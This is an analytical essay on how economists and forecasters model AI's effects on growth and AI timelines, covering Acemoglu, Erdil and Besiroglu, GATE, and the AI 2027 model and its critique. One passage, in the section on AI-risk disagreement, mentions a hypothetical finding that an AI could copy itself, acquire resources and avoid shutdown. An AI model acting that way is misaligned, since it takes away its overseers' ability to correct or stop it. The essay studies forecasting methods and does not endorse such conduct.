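Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect tasks worth 4.6% of GDP within ten years and cut their cost by 14.4% on average. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.66% gain over the decade in total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital), or about 0.07 percentage points a year. If AI affected tasks worth 20% of GDP and cut their cost by 30%, the same formula would give 6%, about nine times as much.

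The 4.6% is itself a product of two published figures. One study found that language models could speed up tasks worth 19.9% of GDP, and another found that using AI would pay in 23% of the cases it examined. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept Acemoglu's formula but looked for other published values to put into it:

| | Low | Baseline | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 18.5% | 60% | 68% |
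| Share of these where using AI would pay | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value of these tasks | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity growth added per year (percentage points) | 0.07 | 0.68 | 1.24 |

The highest result is about 19 times the lowest. Much of the gap comes from the second row. The 23% is from a study of computer vision at current prices, and Aghion and Bunel object that applying it to the whole decade assumes AI won't get any cheaper. It rises to about 50% if computing costs fall by 22% a year and to about 80% if they fall by half each year. Aghion and Bunel conclude that the range mainly shows how uncertain such estimates are, though they give their own baseline to two decimal places.

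Company figures have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* put AI's boost to American labour productivity growth at 1.8 percentage points a year, based on estimates by the company's AI model, Claude, of how much time it saved on each task. The figure fell by about half when the company accounted for the tasks at which Claude fails, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

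All the results in the table also share a source of structural uncertainty, because the formula covers cheaper production of goods and services but leaves out any help AI gives in discovering new ones. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on LessWrong, objects that Acemoglu claims to assess AI's effect on the whole economy but excludes the most important channels at the start. No choice of values for the four inputs can correct the omission, because none of them represents a faster rate of discovery. Acemoglu does state the condition that AI's effects come from cost savings and productivity improvements in particular tasks.

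### The argument for explosive growth

The high estimates start from the channel Acemoglu leaves out. Davidson argues that economic growth accelerated for most of history because more ideas led to more output, which supported more people, who had more ideas. This feedback loop broke around 1880, when people in richer societies began having fewer children. AI that could do people's work would restore it.

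Whether growth then accelerates depends on returns to scale, meaning whether doubling every input more than doubles output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a simple model in which output is

Y = A × K^β.

A is the level of technology, and K is capital, which now includes the machines that run the AI workers. If β is 1, doubling capital doubles output, because a second copy of every factory and worker makes as much as the first. If land or energy runs short, β is lower. Technology improves with spending on research, but ideas get harder to find. The return to research, r, is the percentage by which technology eventually rises for each 1% rise in research effort.

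Suppose people invest a fixed share of output, and output rises by 1%. Capital eventually rises by 1%, which adds β% to output, and technology rises by r%, which adds another r%. The original 1% therefore leads to a further increase of (r + β)%. Growth accelerates if r + β is greater than 1, because each round of increases is larger than the last, and slows down if r + β is less than 1.

Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32, from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on the American economy. The threshold for β is then 0.68. At β = 0.75, r + β is 1.07 and output in the model goes to infinity in a finite time, while at β = 0.6 it is 0.92 and growth gradually falls toward zero. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it hard for β to get below the threshold, but nobody has measured β in an economy where AI does the work.

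Their second argument requires cheap AI workers but not increasing returns. If an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain, which they put at 10¹⁵ operations per second, it costs about $15,000. In their model, growth then exceeds 30% a year as long as people invest at least 20% of output, as Western countries have often done. But the figure for the brain is a best guess. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computation, it would cost $150,000, and people would have to invest 100% of output for the same growth. A tenfold fall in chip prices would bring the requirement back to 20%, though they conservatively assume no such fall.

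Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. By their account, Davidson tentatively gave explosive growth a 30% chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Both probabilities are judgements about how far to trust the growth equations, not results of the equations, which either produce explosive growth or don't, depending on the inputs. The objections to unexplained probabilities therefore apply to both.

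### Returns to research in AI software

Some people expect the feedback loop to start within AI research, with better software running on the same chips. Here A is the efficiency of AI software, and doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Capital is fixed, so β drops out and the threshold is r = 1.

In the simplest version of this model, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(r−1). Ten doublings of A multiply the growth rate by 2^(10(r−1)). If r is 0.8, this is 2⁻², so progress slows to a quarter of its original rate. If r is 1.2, it is 2², and progress becomes four times as fast. At exactly 1 the growth rate never changes. (A fuller version adds a parameter φ for how much past discoveries help or hinder new ones. The growth rate is then proportional to A^((1−φ)(r−1)). As long as φ is below 1, this changes how quickly progress speeds up or slows down but leaves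 the threshold at r = 1.)

The most recent attempt to calibrate such a model puts r almost exactly on the threshold. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. But they also list other published estimates of software progress. The last column of this table shows what r would be if research effort still tripled:

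| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 0.83 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.00 |
| 3.5-fold | All software | 1.14 |
| 10-fold | All software | 2.10 |

The growth of research effort is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading companies grew two- or threefold a year, and note that outsiders don't know how the companies divide their research spending. If effort only doubled each year, the threefold estimate of software progress would give an r of 1.58.

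AI doesn't yet do all the research, so r alone isn't enough to tell whether AI is already speeding itself up. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also estimate how much software efficiency raises AI's ability, and how much that ability raises research effort. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and find that tripling software efficiency adds about seven points. If r is 1, progress can sustain itself only if those seven points also triple research effort, which requires each point to raise research effort by roughly 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, which suggests an increase of only about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers exaggerated, and conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining.

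This conclusion reverses if software efficiency grows tenfold a year, because r is then 2.1 and the requirement falls to about 7% per point, below 9%. Cunningham and colleagues don't make this calculation, and it may overstate the case, because research effort has probably also grown more than threefold recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Still, both conclusions rest on published figures. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough, and say self-sustaining acceleration could come soon because each point of ability seems to be adding more than it used to.

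The form of the model is also in doubt. The calibration assumes that AI capability depends on software efficiency (A) multiplied by training compute (T). In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues accept that other researchers have conclusively shown this form to be wrong, because software advances have mostly helped large models. They give an extreme alternative, in which capability depends on min(A, T) × T. As long as T is larger than A, both formulas give A × T. But if AI researchers pushed A past T while compute stayed fixed, the alternative would give T², and further software improvements would not raise capability.

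### Whether researchers can replace compute

AI researchers need compute for experiments as well as ideas to test. If AI provides a thousand times as much research labour and no more compute for experiments, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists often use a formula in which this elasticity is constant. With equal weights on compute K and labour L, research output is

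(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity. The table holds compute fixed and shows how many times research output rises:

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, research output can never reach much more than twice its original level, because there is too little compute to test the extra ideas, whereas at 2 it can grow without limit. Forecasts based on these two values differ by a factor of more than 100 if labour increases a thousandfold. But they differ by less than a tenth if labour only doubles, which would be easy to miss in real data.

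This strengthens the innovation economist Matt Clancy's objection that explosive-growth models go beyond the range of past experience. Equations that fit a century of gradual change well may fail when an input grows a thousandfold. Erdil and Besiroglu concede this and give it as one of two reasons they are not highly confident in their own estimate.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from what AI companies buy. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by using much more compute per researcher, and the size of its response gives the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

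The first model gave an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 2.58, which means they are good substitutes. The second assumed that what matters is how many experiments a company can run at the scale of its largest AI models. Those AI models kept growing, so each experiment became more expensive even though computing became cheaper. From the same 27 observations, the second model gave an elasticity of −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative in this model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

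The answers have opposite implications. If the elasticity is above 1, better software can set off an explosion as long as r is above 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If it is below 1, an explosion requires past discoveries to make new ones so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would have caused one. They find that implausible. They don't know which model is right, because the first has somewhat better data but the second fits a reasonable view of how AI research works.

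The data are also weak, because companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio of research to training compute wouldn't affect the elasticity if the true ratio stayed constant, but it would if the true ratio changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate of the elasticity could be badly wrong because a fixed ratio implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

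Whitfill and Wu repeated their analysis in several ways and reported "qualitatively similar" answers each time. In most of these published checks, the first model's elasticity stayed between 2.3 and 2.8. It fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they changed how they calculated the price of compute. By their definition, an elasticity below 1 makes compute and researchers complements, which changes the condition for an explosion. The standard error of the 0.89 estimate is 0.10, so the true value could also be slightly above 1. The two models disagree less consistently than the summary suggests, and the headline figure of 2.58 depends heavily on the choice of how to calculate the price of compute.

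### Weak links in the wider economy

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, thinks the economy as a whole resembles the 0.5 column in the table more than the 2 column. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In his view, growth won't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks.

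The economics blog Conversable Economist describes some of his calculations. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, and with an elasticity of 0.5 between software and everything else, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. In another illustration, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which is half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%.

That 19% depends heavily on how easily the unlimited inputs can replace the other half. The constant-elasticity formula gives this figure if half of all inputs become unlimited and the elasticity is 0.2. With an elasticity of 0.5, GDP would double, and at 1 or above it would rise without limit. The blog rightly calls such calculations illustrative, because even someone who agrees with Jones about weak links could reasonably expect a gain five times as large.

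Some direct evidence supports weak links. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, presumably because writing code is only one part of producing software. History also supports Jones. A desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person still grows by about 2% a year. But computers never replaced most workers, so this record can't show what would happen if AI did.

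In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) fit a more detailed model to American data. They estimate that, at the level of individual tasks, the productivity of capital has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of labour. The main benefit of automation is therefore to replace people, who improve slowly, with machines that improve quickly. Their draft is labelled "Preliminary — the numbers may change". *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) summarises the draft's forecasts as output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100.

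*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* considers the model reasonable as a history of automation but doubts its use for forecasting. Jones and Tonetti treat the difficulty of finding ideas as a fixed feature of the economy, which they can estimate from more than forty years of data. AI might change that difficulty by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. Companies would also have strong reasons to direct research at the remaining bottlenecks, whereas new ideas in the model improve all tasks. The essay suggests several such changes but doesn't build a model that includes them, which it admits is the hard part.

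### Knife edges, omissions and conditional forecasts

The economist Samuel Hammond criticises growth models of AI for relying on knife-edge assumptions. In economics, a knife-edge result holds only if a parameter has exactly the right value. In the software model, this criticism applies more strongly to steady growth, which requires r to be exactly 1, than to explosive growth, which occurs at any value above 1. Erdil and Besiroglu stress that explosive growth appears in many kinds of growth model once AI can replace labour. However, published figures imply values of r from 0.37 to 2.1, so nobody knows whether r is above or below 1. An exact growth rate or date from such a model would be false precision even if the equations were right.

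Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, is more concerned about the step before the mathematics, when the modeller simplifies the world into a few variables. The results can't account for anything left out at that step. The models in this debate usually represent AI as extra labour or capital. They have no variable for who controls the AI, whether property rights survive, or what governments do when most people lose their jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss at length how regulation could slow growth, but separately from the equations that produce explosive growth. A funder who reads only the growth rate may overlook these political questions.

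Modellers reply that their results are conditional on their assumptions, which is a fair description of much of the work. A well-known review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, for example, sets out scenarios from a moderate acceleration to infinite output in finite time without predicting which will occur. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explicitly leaves compute bottlenecks for future research. Conditional forecasts can be very useful because they show which facts would settle a disagreement. Whitfill and Wu, for instance, showed both sides that it matters whether small experiments can replace large ones.

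But even when a model's author states every condition clearly, other people can easily drop the conditions when they repeat the figures, which then look like predictions. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, introduce Acemoglu as someone who envisions AI raising American GDP by less than 2% over ten years, without mentioning that his formula leaves out AI's contribution to research. Readers could just as easily drop the "if AI can replace labour" from Erdil and Besiroglu's results.

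### The precedent of climate economics

Economists have already had a similar dispute about climate change. Integrated assessment models combine equations for the climate and the economy, and governments have used them to estimate the damage in dollars from a tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2013 Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called them close to useless for policy. He argued that the modellers' choice of discount rate, which sets how much future losses count today, was arbitrary but had a huge effect on the results. He also argued that their equations for the economic damage from warming had no basis in theory or data, and that the models gave no information about the chance of a climate catastrophe, which he thought mattered most. He concluded that they gave an illusory impression of knowledge and precision.

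Defenders of the models replied that a government deciding on a regulation has to put some value on emissions, and that leaving them out values them at zero. They also thought the models were more useful for comparing policies and finding which assumptions matter than for producing a single figure. Pindyck proposed instead asking experts for their opinions about extreme outcomes. This avoids elaborate equations, but it relies on the kind of judgement that critics of AI forecasts also distrust.

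The research group Epoch AI deliberately built a model of AI in the same form. The model, *GATE* (2025), links three parts. Investment buys chips and better software, the resulting compute lets AI take over more tasks, and this automation raises output, some of which goes back into AI. Users can change the settings on a website and see the new results immediately. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* says the model has over forty parameters and that its optional extras can make it especially unstable.

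GATE's default settings produced world economic growth of 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho, who worked on the model, call this "extremely unlikely" to be right. The same settings implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of its output. At the time, a plan to spend $500 billion seemed enormous. Potlogea and Ho admit they don't fully understand the discrepancy. They suggest that investors may be too cautious or may have noticed something the model gets wrong.

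Potlogea and Ho then added three assumptions that slow growth: developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers can't move to new tasks. With all three, the model still produced growth of 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and explosive growth around full automation. They were reluctant to add more, because at some point they would be forcing the model to give the answer they wanted. Anyone building such a model must either reject results that seem implausible, so that their prior expectations partly determine the forecast, or publish figures they don't believe.

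Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts, not its own predictions, and warns that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. Potlogea and Ho therefore draw mostly qualitative conclusions. They were surprised that bottlenecks between tasks did so little to prevent rapid growth, and they now find it hard to justify being nearly certain either that explosive growth is impossible or that it will happen.

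Even these patterns depend on the assumptions. GATE's default setting for bottlenecks corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6 between tasks. In the constant-elasticity formula, unlimited output from half of all tasks would then almost triple GDP, whereas an elasticity of 0.2 gives the 19% increase in Jones's illustration. Potlogea and Ho tried much tighter bottlenecks and found that these usually did not prevent a large acceleration. But GATE also assumes that enough compute will eventually automate every task, and bottlenecks matter less as the number of tasks left to humans approaches zero.

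GATE assumes that the share of tasks AI can do rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute until it reaches 100%. This assumption plays a similar part to the damage equations Pindyck criticised. Users can change where the line starts and ends, but nobody has observed more than its beginning. An extra feature for uncertainty gives investors several possible paths, some of which level off before full automation, and lets them learn over time which one is true. The true path always leads to full automation, so the feature can show how doubt might delay investment, but not what would happen if automation levelled off.

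## Whether explicit numbers expose errors and narrow disagreement

Defenders of explicit numbers say that they let outsiders find mistakes in an argument and let people who disagree see exactly where they differ, and that discussion then brings those people closer together. The record on AI strongly supports the first claim, only partly supports the second, and gives almost no support to the third.

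### How the AI 2027 timeline model worked

The best-documented case of error-finding concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) found claims about the future "often frustratingly vague" and tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible. They released a timeline model with its code and offered to pay people who found faults in their work. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

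The model estimated when the leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extended METR's measurements of AI "time horizons". An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The calculation started from a horizon of 15 minutes, with the first doubling taking about 4.5 months. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while Nikola Jurkovic, who built the model with him, thought six weeks would be enough.

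The date depended heavily on the shape of the growth curve. Lifland and Jurkovic gave 45% weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

T(n) = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

Any finite number of doublings takes less than 45 months in total, and the time horizon becomes infinite at 45 months. The table compares this with ordinary exponential growth, assuming 2,000 working hours per year.

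| Change in time horizon | Doublings | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to six weeks | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to ten years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to ten years | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates of the necessary horizon differed by a factor of 80. Under ordinary exponential growth, their dates would be 28 months apart, but under the accelerating curve they are only eight months apart.

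The full model added a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough. It also accounted for AI speeding up research along the way, and randomly sampled the uncertain inputs many times to produce a distribution of dates.

### What titotal found

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model and its code. A main objection was that the accelerating curve reaches infinity on the same date wherever it starts. As the last row of the table shows, an AI limited to tasks lasting 15 billionths of a second would become a superhuman coder only eight months later than one that could manage 15-minute tasks. A Reddit user had tried the lower starting point in the full simulation and found that the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

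titotal found little evidence for this curve or for the figure of 10%, which the modellers had entered as if it were certain. METR had only 11 data points. titotal drew two accelerating curves through them, each with three adjustable parameters, and they fitted about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

The reasoning also contained mistakes. The write-up argued that growth was more likely to be superexponential because companies had begun releasing their models sooner after training them. titotal showed that a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is, so it counted against superexponential growth, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

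The model's more elaborate version, which its makers preferred, began with the date when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The write-up fitted a curve to past scores, which gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027. But the simulation didn't use the curve. The forecasters had entered their own estimates, and Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. (titotal made a mistake here too, by saying that the write-up had left out these estimates, and retracted it.)

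titotal exposed the most consequential error by running the model backwards. In Lifland's median inputs, AI multiplied the speed of research by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 once superhuman coders arrived. Extended back to 2022, the formula gave a multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean AI tools were slowing researchers down. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* traced this to a bug. Halfway to the milestone, the code gave a multiplier of √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply the formula only to the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.87. Fixing this bug alone made the median date nine months later.

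### What the authors conceded and disputed

The team paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Fixing all the problems the two had pointed out, along with a few smaller ones, moved the simpler version's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo had at first replied that the criticisms didn't significantly move their overall median, but Lifland later added that they might.

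They still denied that the model was bad. They argued that the alternative to modelling is intuition alone, which is worse than intuition combined with a flawed model. They also defended superexponential growth, and now thought it deserved a probability above 45%. They argued that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, which ordinary exponential growth never reaches. They also argued that very long tasks all draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that masters these should improve at all long tasks together.

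They replied to the nanosecond example that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. This is a reasonable defence of the formula, but the date when the horizon becomes infinite still depends entirely on the first doubling time and the 10% by which each doubling is shorter than the last, and the evidence for the 10% is thin. Lifland tried to check it by guessing how much easier some doublings are than others, without looking at what his guesses would imply. His comparison of hours with weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, and his comparison of weeks with years implied 30%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon would become infinite after 64 months at 7% and after 15 months at 30%.

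With the bug fixed, the model's accelerating curve also matches METR's earlier data much better than before, and the ordinary exponential matches the earliest points worse. The AI Futures Project attributed the good fit largely to luck, because nobody had checked the fit before publication.

### How the dates moved afterwards

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave for AGI over the years, including these:

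| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 (early in the year for Kokotajlo, July for Lifland) | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland gave the corrections to the model as one reason for moving his forecast from 2031 to 2033, so the critique changed his own view as well as the model's output.

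By August 2026, the AI Futures Project thought that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, and people who disagreed about superexponential growth could get vastly different dates. Titotal's critique had made both points or come close to them. The team now gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, and also added a method based on company revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people had chosen the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

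The forecasts then moved sharply in the other direction. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. When they kept only the simulations that matched this speed-up, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The team investigated why its model had given the speed-up such a low probability, but reached no firm conclusion.

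Correcting real errors in a model therefore doesn't necessarily make its forecasts more accurate. The 2025 corrections moved the date away from 2027, and new evidence moved it back. This doesn't refute titotal's complaint that the original model didn't justify its date. But because the team had given such a speed-up a small probability, the forecast's failure was unmistakable. Someone who had written in August only that AI was "starting to speed up research" would not have had an error to explain in November.

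Critics also soon began checking the new forecast. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, re-examined a figure he had used himself. He had shown that METR's findings made sense if AI made each Anthropic researcher seven times as fast. This seemed cautious because staff had reported twelve in informal polls. He then calculated that a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its compute for experiments, than give up its best AI models. He doubted that the researchers would agree with either statement.

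OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3, which would raise the overall pace of progress by only 10% to 12%. He expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. The comparison probably understates the full effect of AI, because GPT-5.2 was already useful. Even so, turning "seven times as fast" into a choice about staff gave him a way to test a figure he had accepted a few weeks before.

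### Biological anchors

An older forecast had a similar history. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a draft report for Open Philanthropy that used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The lowest of her "biological anchors" was the computation a human brain performs while growing up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 10⁹ seconds, or 30 years, this comes to 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all the computation by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, which she put at about 10⁴¹ operations. Her estimates for training a neural network roughly as powerful as the brain fell between these.

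Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one probability distribution. She then projected how much computation a developer could afford each year as chips became cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew. Her median date was around 2050. Two years later she moved it to around 2040, partly because she now thought an AI able to automate AI research would be enough.

Cotra's explicit distribution made some objections easy to state. It gave roughly even odds that a trillion times the computation used for the largest AI models of 2020 would be enough to train transformative AI, even without better algorithms. Kokotajlo thought the odds were much higher, and this accounted for most of the difference between their forecast dates. Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection could not be expressed by changing the weights in her distribution, because he rejected the whole method. He argued that AI would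 use computation so differently from a brain that biological figures are almost useless for predicting the date.

Open Philanthropy used the report both as a forecast and as a bound. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky drew on it and on other evidence to estimate the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Lifland's median in 2021 was roughly the same as Karnofsky's. In his reply to Yudkowsky, however, Karnofsky treated the report more as a rough upper limit on how long transformative AI might take than as a way to pick a year. Its arrival in 2030 would be consistent with an upper limit of 2050 but far from a best guess of 2050.

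Davidson's later model of how quickly AI might take off inspired much of the *AI 2027* team's work. The AI Futures Project says that some of the model's key inputs were far off, and that correcting them moved the model's median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

### Whether a verbal argument could have been corrected

The reasoning behind the *AI 2027* model also exists as a verbal argument: AI can do longer and longer programming tasks, it will soon speed up its own development, and so superhuman coders could be only a few years away. titotal couldn't have run that argument backwards to 2022 or found that one step was worth nine months. But titotal could correct the claim about shrinking release delays without the code, because that claim, though made in words, was definite enough to check.

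A verbal argument wouldn't have contained a coding bug. Some of the critique corrected errors that the modelling itself had introduced, so not all of it counts as a benefit of using numbers. The remaining benefit is that everyone could see how much each correction mattered.

One person's predictions for the same year allow a closer comparison. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on a blog where Cotra writes, reviews the blogger's forecasts from January. By early March, one of them, a figure for AI's time horizon on software tasks, already seemed clearly too low. The blogger had also predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. By the summer the blogger thought this prediction had clearly failed too, but on a closer look the failure was more ambiguous.

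Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone finds the mistakes. *The practical value of flawed models* describes how its author tried the *AI 2027* simulation before titotal's critique appeared. He distrusted the superexponential curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but missed most of the other problems. A bug in the best-known graph by Lifland and Kokotajlo's team went unnoticed for much longer. The graph was supposed to show each doubling of the time horizon becoming 15% easier, but the code applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm. The team found the bug well after titotal had criticised the graph on other grounds, when the graph had already been on the website and social media for months.

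### Whether readers noticed the caveats

When the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, but their medians were later. They therefore gave AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The most likely year can still be unlikely, because the probability is spread over many later years. Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder was 2028 at the time, and Lifland's was 2030.

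Journalists often missed the distinction between the mode and the median. In November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 was the mode. When the team published a new model at the end of the year, the *Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others had compared the old mode with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was. Several newspapers also attributed the website's default forecast to Kokotajlo, though it used Lifland's inputs.

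The authors were partly responsible for the confusion. They put the year in the title, and they admitted that they hadn't reported their medians very prominently. The website repeatedly warned readers that the future was uncertain, but the timeline model had no explicit warning about how much it relied on intuition until they added one after the critique. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they had tried to get the most important points right, and then had to fill in details that they knew were individually unlikely, such as the AI's exact goals.

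Newspaper headlines suggest that a forecast's date reaches more people than its caveats do. They don't show what most readers believed, though, and nobody seems to have surveyed those readers. Specialists could correct the model because they read the appendices and the code, which few readers of a news story see.

### Where the two sides disagree about AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, tested whether numbers can show where a disagreement lies. The institute recruited 11 experts in relevant subjects who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The two groups worked together for about eight weeks and estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover for at least a million years.

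| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The institute also asked them to find cruxes, defined in this study as questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top cruxes would, on average, close the 20-point gap by about one percentage point, or 5%.

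This is a small effect for a question chosen because it mattered to both sides. The effect can be small because evidence that moves both sides in the same direction can leave them further apart, as some invented figures show. Suppose the concerned group gives such a finding a 60% chance, and would raise its estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 25% if the finding came and lower it to 12.5% if it didn't. The sceptics give the finding a 10% chance, and would raise their estimate from 0.12% to 0.6% if it came and lower it to about 0.07% if it didn't. If the finding comes, the sceptics' estimate rises fivefold, yet the gap grows from 20 percentage points to more than 24. The gap shrinks only if the finding doesn't come.

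The exercise was more successful at showing where the two groups roughly agreed. Their estimates were much closer when the institute asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including large falls in population and very low well-being. The concerned group put the chance of such harm from AI at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. So the sceptics mainly doubted that AI would destroy humanity this century, and weren't confident that it would turn out well.

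The exact definition of catastrophe explained less of the disagreement. The institute also asked for the chance that more than 60% of people would die within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics gave 1%, eight times their figure for existential catastrophe, but the concerned group gave 32%. The institute concluded that the groups differed mostly in their long-run expectations and their general view of how the world works, and much less in their forecasts for the next few years.

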